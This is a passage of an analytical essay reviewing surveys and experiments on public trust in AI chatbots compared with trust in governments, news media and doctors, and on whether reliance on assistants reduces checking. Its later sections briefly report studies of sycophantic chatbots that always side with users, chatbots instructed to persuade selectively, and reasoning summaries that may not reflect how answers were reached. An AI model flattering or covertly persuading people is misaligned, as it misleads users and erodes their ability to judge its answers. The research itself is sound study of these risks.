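*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), a survey that also recruited through Prolific, gives some idea of the size of the effect. Its 2,002 participants, who answered in December 2025, matched the UK population by age, gender and region. But 93 per cent of them had used a chatbot, compared with 58 per cent of the public in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. Of the participants, 59 per cent had a university degree and 89 per cent rated their digital skills as good or very good.

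About 68 per cent of the British survey's sample used chatbots weekly, compared with 35 per cent in the Ipsos survey. In the British survey, weekly users had between 3.3 and 4.5 times the odds of other people of trusting what chatbots told them. For information about elections, 63 per cent of the sample trusted chatbots at least somewhat. If the sample had the same proportion of weekly users as the Ipsos survey, and the odds of trust in each group stayed the same, that figure would fall to between 51 and 54 per cent.

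If trust in the news media stayed the same, the correction would move chatbots from slightly ahead of newspapers and television to slightly behind them on elections, where 56 per cent of participants trusted newspapers and television. Chatbots would stay ahead on health, where they led by 67 to 42 per cent. Experts were well ahead of both on each topic.

Similar distortions affect other international surveys. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on a University of Melbourne online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. The survey's Nigerian participants were more urban and better educated than Nigerians generally. The differences between countries held after the researchers controlled for age and education, so an online sample can still be useful for some comparisons, but it is a weak basis for estimating what share of the world trusts chatbots.

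### The same public, asked different questions

Americans gave chatbots much lower marks in *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The centre questioned 1,036 US adults between July 29 and August 10, using a probability-based panel, for which the pollster selects households at random instead of relying on volunteers. Only about 10 per cent responded, so the sample may still be unrepresentative. Participants rated 15 sources of information about the government, and chatbots came last. Seven per cent trusted chatbots a great deal or quite a bit, compared with 11 per cent for federal agencies, 20 per cent for national newspapers and 27 per cent for public television and radio.

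Other pollsters got results in between. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US citizens, from March 31 to April 2, how much they trusted AI with four tasks. Nearly half trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23 per cent trusted it to make ethical decisions. The Reuters Institute's annual survey of news habits, the *Digital News Report*, found that 20 per cent of people trusted news in AI answers, according to GIJN's *‘Unsettled Time’* (2026).

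| Survey | Participants | What they trusted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogues, May 2025 | 1,052 people in 68 countries | Their chatbot to act in their best interests | 58% |
| Enock and Margetts, December 2025 | 2,002 UK adults | Chatbots' information about elections, at least somewhat | 63% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | 1,099 US citizens | AI to provide accurate information, a great deal or a fair amount | 47% |
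| *Digital News Report* 2026 | Almost 100,000 people in 48 markets | News in AI answers | 20% |
| AP-NORC, July–August 2026 | 1,036 US adults | Chatbots' information about the government, a great deal or quite a bit | 7% |

Part of the gap between the two surveys comes from what each pollster counts as trust. AP-NORC's figure rises from 7 to 29 per cent if it includes people with a moderate amount of trust, which is probably closer to what "somewhat" means in the British survey. The subject also matters, since people who trust a chatbot on physics may not trust it on the government. But 51 per cent of the Americans trusted national newspapers at least moderately, far more than trusted chatbots, so different labels don't fully explain the gap.

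People who have never used a chatbot for the purpose a survey asks about also lower the averages. Among people who use chatbots for news, 44 per cent trust what they get, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026). Perhaps using chatbots for news makes people trust them more, or perhaps only people who already trusted chatbots try them for news. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. If use does increase trust, trust will grow as use spreads.

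### How many people use assistants, and for what

Chatbot use has grown. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Forty-nine per cent use chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024, although Pew changed its question slightly in between. About a quarter use them daily. Of all adults, 42 per cent said they use chatbots to search for information, 20 per cent for medical advice and 13 per cent for news.

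Wording affects even these figures. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent of US adults have used at least one major AI tool. That includes people who tried one once and gave up, and perhaps people who used only tools that Pew would not count as chatbots.

The premise most needs support in the case of news, because newspapers depend more than other overseers on people relying on them. Few people use chatbots for news. The *Digital News Report* found that 10 per cent of people did so each week in 2026, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Among people under 35, about one in six did. Press Gazette (2026) notes that the share was not rising in the United Kingdom or the United States. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) calls these users "a small but growing share of the public".

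AP-NORC found that the share of US adults who get information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day rose from 6 per cent in 2024 to 11 per cent in 2026. This doesn't contradict Press Gazette, because AP-NORC's comparison covers two years and a different activity. Someone who asks a chatbot how to renew a passport is getting information about the government, but probably wouldn't call it news.

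The 11 per cent is close to the 12 per cent of Americans who get information about the government from federal agencies every day, and below the 19 per cent who get it from a national newspaper. AP-NORC also asked where people first go to check whether news about the midterm elections is true. Four per cent named a chatbot, 3 per cent a federal agency and 2 per cent a national newspaper.

The most common answer by far, at 37 per cent, was an internet search. Many of these searches probably end with an AI answer, because search engines now put AI summaries above their links, and 60 per cent of US adults told Pew they read them. Surveys that ask only about chatbots therefore miss some of people's reliance on AI.

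Most people leaving newspapers and television are not going to assistants. In the *Digital News Report*, the average across the markets shows social media and video networks overtaking both television and news organisations' own sites and apps as sources of news for the first time. In AP-NORC's survey, 42 per cent of Americans get information about the government from social media every day, almost four times as many as get it from chatbots.

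### Trust in institutions before and after chatbots

The Collective Intelligence Project presents its results as a sign that trust is shifting from governments to chatbots. Its trust surveys cover only part of one year, so they cannot show where people placed their trust before then. That requires looking at longer trends, many of which began well before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

Trust in national governments has recently been steady in most rich democracies. The OECD (2026) surveyed 33 of its member countries and found that 40 per cent of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government, while 43 per cent had low trust or none. It reports that trust has stabilised after an earlier decline. People tended to trust the courts, the police and the civil service significantly more than national governments. This is mildly reassuring, because courts and civil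 servants carry out much of the oversight that rests on legal power.

The public relations firm Edelman reports bleaker results in its 2026 Trust Barometer, a survey of 33,000 people in 28 countries. *Crisis of Trust 2026* (DiResta, 2026) summarises how people said recent events had changed their trust. On balance, national government leaders lost 16 points and major news organisations lost 11, while neighbours, family and friends gained 11, as did co-workers. These figures are based on people's recollections of how their trust changed, which are less reliable than repeated measurements.

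DiResta also points out that Edelman's theme for 2005 was "Trust Shifts from Authorities to Peers", so Edelman was describing the same shift seventeen years before ChatGPT was released. Edelman's country comparisons need particular care because some of the highest scores come from China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where people may hesitate to criticise the authorities to a pollster.

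Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* notes that trust in the US government has been low for decades and is now among the lowest in nearly seventy years of polling. AI assistants can't have caused a decline that took place mostly before they existed, though they may benefit from it.

Trust in news fell three points in a year to 37 per cent, the lowest since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015, and it fell in 29 of 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. The decline overlaps with the spread of assistants, but also with the growth of video creators and widespread suspicion of media owners and politicians. In 26 of the countries, 70 per cent of people thought media owners had undue influence over the news, and the same share thought politicians did.

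In the United States, trust in federal agencies depends heavily on who is president. AP-NORC has asked people three times how much they trust these agencies for information about the government. The following shares trust them at least a moderate amount:

| | 2020 (Trump) | 2024 (Biden) | 2026 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 48% | 26% | 49% |
| Independents | 35% | 37% | 41% |
| Democrats | 56% | 72% | 41% |

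(AP-NORC's list of key findings describes the 2024 and 2026 figures as "a great deal or quite a bit" of trust, but its detailed results show that they include moderate trust.)

Republicans' trust ended almost exactly where it had been under the first Trump administration. Democrats' trust ended 15 points below its 2020 level, so the change of president doesn't fully explain their decline. Independents' trust rose slightly. Republicans' trust nearly doubled in the same two years that daily use of chatbots for government information nearly doubled, and nothing in the overall pattern suggests that people lost trust in the agencies because they had started using chatbots.

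Strong trust in federal agencies changed less symmetrically between the parties. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who trusted the agencies a great deal or quite a bit fell from 30 to 12 per cent, while the Republican share rose only from 8 to 9 per cent. The Republicans' recovery was almost all in moderate trust. This helps to explain why strong trust in federal information fell overall on many topics. AP-NORC reports that it fell from 26 to 16 per cent on health care, for example, and from 25 to 15 per cent on jobs and unemployment. If the agencies' authority depends on people who trust them strongly, they have lost much of it, whether or not assistants contributed.

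### Trust, use and deference

Surveys of trust and surveys of use don't measure deference, meaning whether people actually rely on an answer. Trust and use can also differ widely. AP-NORC found that social media is Americans' most common daily source of information about the government, yet only 12 per cent trust it strongly. Public television and radio are the most trusted sources, but fewer than half as many people use them daily as use social media. People tend to use convenient sources, and they may discount much of what they see there.

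People's stated trust in AI can differ just as widely from their willingness to defer to it. In the Global Dialogues, almost 40 per cent of participants thought an AI system would weigh their interests more fairly than a person would, and about 31 per cent favoured the person. But only 3.7 per cent were willing to let AI make the choice, CleanTechnica reports. The share willing to let AI act autonomously fell from roughly 30 per cent to just over 22 per cent within a year, according to Project Liberty.

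These figures concern decisions rather than beliefs, so they are not good evidence against the second premise. People can make every decision themselves and still depend on an assistant for the facts. The woman who asked her phone about an AI agent, for example, decided for herself to connect her bank card, but she based that decision on the assistant's answer.

In the Global Dialogues, 44.5 per cent of participants felt more certain of their beliefs after talking to AI, and 4.8 per cent felt less certain. This suggests that many people give some weight to what a chatbot tells them. It could also mean that the chatbot agreed with what they already thought, so they became more confident without adopting their beliefs from it.

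The premise holds only if people defer to AI assistants on questions that overseers also try to answer. Stated trust is only indirect evidence of that deference. Usage is more informative because it sets an upper limit on how many people could be deferring, though it leaves out those who come across AI answers in search results. If 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news each week, and 44 per cent of those users trust the news they get, then between 4 and 5 per cent of the public both use and trust chatbots for news. Even if that share doubled, most people who follow the news would still get it elsewhere.

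The limit is much higher for other information, since four in ten Americans search for information with chatbots and one in five asks them for medical advice. A question such as "Is this agent safe for me?" is more like those searches than like reading the news, and a consumer regulator's warning or a newspaper's product investigation might have helped with such a question. The premise is therefore fairly plausible for consumer questions but, so far, weak for news about what AI companies have done. A pollster could test it more directly by asking people where they last went to find out whether an AI product was safe, and whether they acted on the answer.

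## Whether trust in AI replaces trust in institutions

The third premise is that people who use assistants come to rely less on institutions, rather than just gaining another source. But the woman who asked her phone about an AI agent might never have read the regulator's findings anyway, in which case using the assistant didn't reduce her reliance on the regulator.

If people replace trust in institutions with trust in AI, those who trust institutions less should trust AI more, producing a negative correlation. The correlation should be positive if trust in governments and scientists carries over to a technology they regulate or develop. A correlation near zero could mean that the two kinds of trust are unrelated, or that some people replace one with the other while others carry trust over, and these effects cancel out.

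### What a correlation can show

Even if people who trust institutions more also trust AI more, trust in AI could still be replacing trust in institutions. Suppose Ana rates her trust in institutions at 8 out of 10 and her trust in AI at 5, while Ben rates his at 5 and 2. A year later, Ana's ratings are 6 and 8, and Ben's are 3 and 5. A survey in either year would find a positive correlation, because Ana trusts both institutions and AI more than Ben does. Yet over the year, Ana and Ben each lost trust in institutions and gained trust in AI.

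A negative correlation between trust in AI and trust in institutions can also mislead, because the loss of trust in institutions may have come first. If the keenest chatbot users are people who gave up on newspapers ten years ago, the correlation will be negative even though chatbots did not cause them to leave and at most made them less likely to come back.

### Distrust of people and trust in machines

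Some of the most direct evidence for substitution comes from content moderation, the work of finding harmful posts on social media. Molina and Sundar (2024), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, asked which users think machines are more accurate and precise than people, and which think machines are too crude for subjective judgments. According to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*, the researchers told 676 Americans that they were helping to test a new moderation system and showed each one of four posts. The system had either flagged the post as hate speech or suicidal ideation or left it alone, and participants learned whether AI, a human or both had made that decision.

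People who were more inclined to distrust others trusted the AI's classification more, apparently because they thought machines were objective and free of ideological bias. Experienced users of information technology tended to trust it less because they doubted that a machine could detect the nuances of language. Conservatives trusted AI moderators more than other participants did, and the researchers suggested this might be because they distrusted mainstream media and social media companies.

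That suggestion is the closest the study comes to addressing trust in institutions. Its main measure was distrust of people in general, and someone who thinks most people are dishonest can still believe what the Federal Trade Commission reports. The researchers could vary who moderated the post but not how distrustful their participants were, so something else about distrustful people may explain the result.

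*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) gives the name "deferred trust" to the idea that distrust of people leads someone to rely instead on AI that seems more neutral or competent. The researchers asked 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia whom they would turn to in 30 situations, choosing from an AI chatbot, a voice assistant such as Siri, a peer, an adult and a priest. Some questions were factual, such as when the light bulb was invented, and others were personal, such as what to do about wanting revenge on someone.

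The students chose adults 35 per cent of the time and AI 28 per cent. They mostly chose AI in factual situations and people in social and moral ones. Students who had said beforehand that they had little trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI.

The format produces some of this result. A student who distrusts priests, peers and adults can choose only AI or voice assistants, and the students on average trusted voice assistants less than AI. They also had to pick a single guide, although outside the experiment they could have asked both a chatbot and a relative. With 55 students, a few unusual people could sway the findings. The larger problem for the third premise is that the scenarios were about personal guidance, and the priest was the closest option to an institution, with no newspaper, regulator or doctor on the list.

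Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, reports on experiments by Shreya Dubey and colleagues with a chatbot called Infobot. It offered summaries of eight articles on climate change, four that took the mainstream scientific view and four that disputed it. Among 177 Americans, those with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted Infobot more than those with weak ones. The result was the same in a second study of 58 people grouped by their beliefs about climate conspiracies.

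The researchers suspect that conspiracy believers found Infobot fair because it gave their views equal space. A newspaper that did the same might also have won them over, so the result may not show trust in AI replacing trust in institutions, although Dubey says that believers tend to distrust mainstream media. Believers opened about as many mainstream summaries as other participants did, though they spent less time on them than on the alternative ones.

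The evidence is weaker still in medicine. *Influencing public acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare delivery* reports a survey in which people with less trust in the health system and in official health advice used AI for health somewhat more (β = −0.194, p = 0.200). If there were no relationship, an association at least that strong would appear by chance about one time in five. In the same survey, 92 per cent trusted a physician's diagnosis of a serious illness, compared with 15 per cent for ChatGPT.

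### When the two rise together

More surveys suggest that trust in institutions carries over to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and concluded that trust in institutions can act as a proxy for confidence in AI systems. Helen Margetts said of a British survey of 3,727 adults that enthusiasm for AI was strongly related to trust in public institutions to manage and regulate it (Oxford Internet Institute, *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*).

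The evidence on trust in science is less clear. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 US adults and found that trust in science was among the main correlates of concern about AI. They used "trust in science" to mean a belief in what science does for society, for example that it lets people overcome almost any problem, which is different from trusting universities. Views of science also seem to carry over to AI only partly. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, based on surveys of Americans in 2024 and 2025, found that people viewed AI science less favourably than science in general.

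The most informative of these studies, Huang, Jia and Pan's *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had used both a domestic AI product, such as DeepSeek, and a foreign one, such as ChatGPT. Participants rated how competent and reliable each assistant was (cognitive trust) and how far they felt it understood and supported them (affective trust). They also rated how much they trusted the government, chiefly in its handling of AI. Trust in government correlated with cognitive trust at 0.28 and with affective trust at 0.22, so it accounts for about 8 and 5 per cent of their variation, respectively.

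The study's estimates for people one standard deviation below and above the average in their trust in government, on a scale from 1 to 5, are more revealing:

| | Low trust in government | High trust in government | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust in DeepSeek | 3.36 | 3.81 | 0.45 |
| Cognitive trust in ChatGPT | 3.38 | 3.62 | 0.24 |
| Affective trust in DeepSeek | 3.20 | 3.68 | 0.48 |
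| Affective trust in ChatGPT | 3.11 | 3.25 | 0.14 |

People who trusted the Chinese government more also trusted ChatGPT more. Trust in the regulator can hardly explain this, since China restricts access to ChatGPT. Some people may simply be more trusting, or give high ratings to everything in a questionnaire. But the same people rated both assistants, so neither tendency explains why trust in DeepSeek rose much more steeply with trust in the government. That difference is the best evidence here that trust in a government extends to the AI it regulates. It comes from one survey of mostly young, highly engaged users, some of whom may have been reluctant to criticise officials.

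If general trust in institutions spread readily to AI, countries with more institutional trust should also trust AI more. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compares Denmark and Romania. Danes are far more likely than Romanians to trust their government (59 to 31 per cent), parliament (67 to 25) and legal system (90 to 45). Yet Romanians trust AI slightly more, at 4.1 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale. Two countries are too few to establish much, and national averages don't show how the two kinds of trust are related among individuals. Within Denmark, the people who trust parliament most might also trust AI most.

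Trust in AI more closely matches opinions about AI's own safeguards. About 47 per cent of Romanians think current laws and safeguards are adequate, compared with 36 per cent of Danes. Lucau and colleagues also cite the University of Melbourne's statistical model of trust in AI across 47 countries, in which confidence in AI's developers and regulation was by far the strongest driver, with a coefficient of 0.62 against 0.11 for knowledge and training. This is partly circular, because confidence in the companies that build AI is in a sense already trust in AI. Still, it suggests that people's view of AI depends more on whether they think somebody has it under control than on what they think of parliament.

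### The World Values Survey

The largest recent study of the question, *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), uses provisional World Values Survey data on whether 40,960 people in 24 countries think artificial intelligence is good or bad for humanity. About 12 per cent had not heard of AI. Among those who gave an opinion, 57 per cent said it was good.

The researchers trained a model to predict these opinions from 287 other survey answers and personal details. Given one person with a favourable view and one with an unfavourable view, the model correctly identifies which is which about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The strongest predictor was whether people thought science and technology made the world better or worse. When the researchers built a separate model for each country, that question was among the ten strongest predictors in all 24,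 at least in some runs, and no other question came close.

This supports carry-over less than it appears to, because whether technology is good for the world and whether AI is good for humanity are similar questions. Flanders and Nungsari partly concede this when they call them "related but distinct". A person can also expect science to achieve a great deal while having a low opinion of the universities and agencies that conduct it.

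Trust in institutions was linked to both favourable and unfavourable views of AI. People who viewed AI favourably tended to trust other people, have confidence in business and social media, and prefer to let experts decide. But once the model accounted for the other answers, having more confidence in government than one's compatriots, or confidence in more political leaders, could shift its prediction towards an unfavourable view.

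The researchers also built a broad index of institutional legitimacy, on which people score highly if they see little corruption and think institutions are competent and honest. It gave a different result from the single questions. In two groups of countries, which together make up 20 of the 24, people with higher scores were more likely to think AI is good for humanity, as carry-over predicts.

Comparing types of people gives some support to the view that trust in AI replaces trust in institutions. Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into eleven profiles by their values and social position, leaving out their views on AI. The profile most favourable to AI, at 62 per cent, consisted of secular individualists with below-average confidence in institutions and the media. But a profile of religious people who were well integrated into institutions was close behind at 61 per cent. Differences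 between profiles accounted for only 0.7 per cent of the variation in opinion about AI, so almost all the disagreement was between people within the same profile.

Even perfectly consistent results would not have revealed substitution, because respondents were not asked what AI would replace. Two people may both call AI good for humanity, one because she trusts her government to use it well and the other because he hopes it will make corrupt officials unnecessary. In a country with equal numbers of each, trust in government and approval of AI might be unrelated on average, even though that trust strongly influenced each person's answer. The researchers call the first route "stewardship" and the second "substitution", and state that their data cannot identify either.

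The question is also remote from assistants. Someone answering it may be thinking of cancer scans, factory jobs or weapons.

### Before and after using an assistant

The third premise is about change, so the best test would measure trust in doctors, the media or government before people start using an AI assistant and again afterwards. No such panel study or experiment seems to have been published by December 2026. The closest studies rely on users' later accounts of their experience or measure something related.

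For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 people in China who had consulted AI about their health and surveyed 546 others. In the survey, people who rated the AI's explanations more highly also trusted physicians more, with a correlation of 0.49. The interviews suggest this is because some patients gained confidence in a diagnosis when the AI agreed with it, and others used the AI to understand what a hurried doctor had meant.

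One patient, by contrast, came to trust her physician less after consulting an AI. The AI suggested that her radiating pain might be shingles, but the physician saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. Her trust in that physician fell when another confirmed that shingles can cause such pain and no breast disease was found. She did not give up on doctors, since a doctor settled the matter, and her lower opinion of the first one may even have been better calibrated.

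The survey was unlikely to find people who had replaced their doctor with a chatbot, because it included only people who had seen a health professional in the previous six months. It also correlated trust in physicians with how good people thought the AI's answers were, rather than with how much they used it. Those who found AI helpful may find most advice helpful.

Patients in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* checked chatbots' answers against what their doctors had told them. They trusted the chatbot more when the answers matched and less when they conflicted. The researchers caution that they did not measure whether chatbot use affected the relationship between patient and doctor.

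Experiments come closer to showing causes, but they haven't directly tested whether trust in AI replaces trust in institutions. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* reports a randomised study in which telling Americans that a doctor used AI lowered their trust in the doctor and their intention to seek help. An institution can therefore lose trust by adopting AI, whether or not its patients use AI assistants themselves. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,000 people saw political news with AI-generated credibility scores. The scores changed how much partisan bias and distrust of institutions affected people's view of the news. If an AI's endorsement can make a distrusted newspaper's story more believable, assistants might sometimes restore trust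 in institutions.

Existing experiments already include most of what a better test would need. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which participants stated their general trust in AI before and after talking to a chatbot that tried to change their minds. Asking about trust in government or the press at both points would have taken perhaps another minute, though a single conversation is unlikely to change views formed over decades.

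Current evidence suggests that people who trust institutions are somewhat more likely to trust AI too, especially where they think institutions have AI under control. This makes it unlikely that most users of AI assistants turned to them because they despise institutions. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that people are consulting assistants instead of institutions, since people can stop consulting a newspaper they still respect. Studies of trust hardly examine how often people change their habits in this way.

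### A study that would decide the matter

A decisive study would recruit people who rarely use assistants and give a random half of them a free subscription and some help in getting started. Researchers would measure everyone's trust in particular institutions, and how often they consult them, at the outset and again over at least a year. The effect on each measure is

effect = (change among people offered the subscription) − (change among everyone else)

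If trust in AI assistants replaces trust in institutions, the first group's change in institutional trust minus the second group's should be negative. If trust in assistants carries over to institutions, the result should be positive, and if assistants merely add a source, it should be close to zero. Subtracting the second group's change removes the influence of elections, scandals and anything else that affects both groups.

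Researchers need to ask about trust and use separately. The studies in *Is trust a zero-sum game?*, on what happens when institutional sources get things wrong, asked participants both how much they trusted each source and how likely they were to use it. The sources ranged from the federal government and academic scientists to favourite podcasts. For the third premise, the list should include regulators and newspapers that cover AI companies. With permission, researchers could also record which sites participants visit, since people remember their reading badly. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* reports a two-wave experiment in which participants also rated an invented news story. Their ratings revealed who tends to claim familiarity with things they cannot have seen. Researchers could use an invented safety warning about an AI product in the same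 way.

The study would have to be big. *Socialized to (Dis)trust?*, which followed members of a Dutch survey panel, found that average trust in most institutions was very stable except among adolescents, whose trust steadily declined. Stability makes a small effect easier to detect, but it also suggests that any effect will be small. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, is roughly

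n = 16(1 − r²) / d²

where r is the correlation between a person's first and last answers. If r is 0.7 and using an assistant shifts trust by a tenth of a standard deviation, each group needs about 800 people. That assumes that everyone offered the subscription uses it and nobody else does. If the offer raises use by only 25 percentage points, the average effect shrinks to a quarter, and each group needs about 13,000.

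Testing whether distrust drives people to AI in the first place would require a second experiment. Researchers could show some participants an accurate report of an institution's mistake, then give all participants a question and record where they look for the answer. If those who had read the report went to an assistant more often, that would be evidence for deferred trust that the Colombian study could not provide.

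Neither experiment would detect a loss that affects everyone at once. If assistants draw away so many paying readers that a newspaper closes, people in both groups lose it, and comparing the groups would show no effect.

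## Whether people who rely on assistants stop checking

The fourth premise is that the checks on AI weaken when the public relies less on institutions. Users could cause part of this weakening if they stop testing what assistants tell them. They would then notice fewer faults, so AI companies, reporters and regulators would hear about fewer.

### From one answer to fewer complaints

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance as rejecting output that is right. It notes that under-reliance can do as much harm but has been studied less.

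Over-reliance could weaken oversight in several steps. A search engine returns a list of documents and leaves the user to judge them, while an assistant merges its sources into one fluent text. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that this makes evaluation optional. If the woman with the new AI agent had used a search engine, she might have seen the newspaper's investigation next to the company's own page, and the disagreement might have made her hesitate. With a single answer, she has nothing to compare. If the answer is wrong, she probably won't notice, so the company gets no complaint, the newspaper gets no tip, and the regulator doesn't learn about the problem.

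Each step in the chain can fail. Some people use assistants to compare sources. In the *Digital News Report* 2026, 35 per cent of people who use chatbots for news said they used them to pull together reports from several outlets, according to The Decoder. Some errors are also obvious. If the agent empties the woman's bank account, she will complain, however much she trusted the assistant.

### Experiments with wrong answers

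Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on whether people learn which assistants to believe. In the first three, psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for, so that it was right in all of the first four discussions for some students and wrong in all four for others. They then measured whether students changed their answer in the fifth discussion, when the adviser always disagreed with them.

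In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average. The adviser argued for the wrong answer. The results for students who talked with it were:

| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each discussion | 67% gave up their right answer | 21% |
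| Students did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, a record of four errors did not protect the students. The difference between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be chance. The instructions for the first experiment, which the later experiments largely reused, had warned that the adviser might be wrong. Students were also more likely to switch when the adviser could argue for its answer in a conversation (42 per cent) than when it only stated its answer (17 per cent).

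Feedback helped students resist a bad adviser, but it made them more likely to follow a good one when it was wrong. Commercial assistants are usually right, so they are more like the good adviser. Users who trust an assistant because of its record may be well calibrated on average and still accept most of its errors.

Someone who asks an assistant for a recipe can find out within the hour whether it was any good, but someone who asks whether an AI company is careful with personal data may never learn if the answer was right. If she does, it will probably be because a journalist, a court or a regulator investigated. People who stop following these institutions therefore lose some of the feedback they need to judge how far to trust their assistant.

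Assistants may also make people less willing to admit ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, while those who could consult it declined 6 per cent of the time.

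Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered correctly 27.5 per cent of the time and people with AI 9.2 per cent. Average confidence, measured in one experiment, was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. When people earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, they consulted the AI somewhat less and got more answers right, but few went back to saying "I don't know". In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, like AI summaries in search results, and the effect was just as large.

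This matters for oversight because people who know they don't have the answer still have a reason to look further. But the AI in the study was almost always wrong, unlike a real assistant, and Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested whether people suspend judgment as rarely when the advice is usually right. The stakes were also tiny, and few people would bother to check the colour of a cartoon turtle at home.

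Neither group of researchers measured whether people check. Jones and colleagues told students not to use outside sources and excluded those who did, while Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked elsewhere. Their experiments show that people often fail to detect errors by thinking about them, but do not show that people have stopped looking things up.

Some earlier experiments summarised in *The Decision to Verify* come closer to showing whether people who rely on assistants stop checking. People who answered medical questions with access to AI checked facts significantly less than others and did worse. Shoppers who researched products with an AI search tool tended to accept its first answer, even on difficult tasks where it was often wrong. Yet on average, people using language models were about as accurate as people using web search. Any harm therefore seems concentrated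 in the cases where the AI is wrong, which are the cases overseers need to hear about.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also found that people benefited less from a model's help when the model was wrong. Showing them the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 46 questions it had answered correctly. On the 76 it had answered wrongly, the gain was only 5 points and could have been due to chance. The help improved people's accuracy overall, but they were poor at catching the model's mistakes.

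### Warnings and explanations

Warning people that an assistant makes mistakes has little effect, perhaps because the warning applies equally to every answer. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that disclaimers hardly lowered readers' trust in AI content. A disclaimer at the top of the page had no more influence than no disclaimer, and some readers became more confident because they took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty.

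Warnings about an AI's motives have worked better, at least in politics. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports that a short notice cut the effect of persuasive chatbots by about 48 per cent among 3,208 Americans. The notice explained that people can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. It did not significantly reduce participants' trust in AI generally. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found, in a British study, that disclosure reduced persuasion. One version showed people the chatbot's exact instructions before the conversation.

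The benefit doesn't extend to every kind of influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warned some of them that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those who saw the warning trusted the chatbot slightly less than the others did and thought it less objective, but they were about as sure that they had been in the right. The estimates allow for a small benefit from the warning, no bigger than the drop in trust. A label can therefore change what people tell a pollster about an assistant without making them much harder to mislead.

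*The Decision to Verify* cites a study in which ChatGPT's explanations made people less accurate when ChatGPT was wrong. Many assistants also display a summary of their "reasoning", which may not match how they reached the answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that these summaries encourage users to defer to the assistant, but they have not tested this in an experiment. Similarly, statements of confidence help only if the assistant expresses less confidence when it is wrong.

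### How many people follow the links

Users can check an answer by following its source links, but few do so regularly. The *Digital News Report* found that 4 per cent of people always or often click from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19 per cent for search engines and 17 per cent for social media.

But the 4 per cent is a share of everyone surveyed in 27 markets, and only about 10 per cent of them use chatbots for news each week. If everyone who regularly clicks through were among these weekly users, about two in five weekly users would be doing so, which is twice the rate for search engines if everybody uses those. The true share is probably lower, because some of the people who click through may use chatbots less often or for other things. Still, the survey doesn't show that chatbot users check less than search engine users.

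Among chatbot users who follow links, 44 per cent said they clicked to verify facts and 43 per cent to check the source, higher shares than among people coming from search or social media. Such checking is useful to oversight even when it is rare.

The figures for AI summaries in search results are lower. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that under 1 per cent of people who see one of Google's AI Overviews click on a link to check it. Unlike chatbot users, most of these people never chose to consult an AI. But many only wanted a film's running time or the capital of Peru, and had no good reason to check.

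### Becoming more certain

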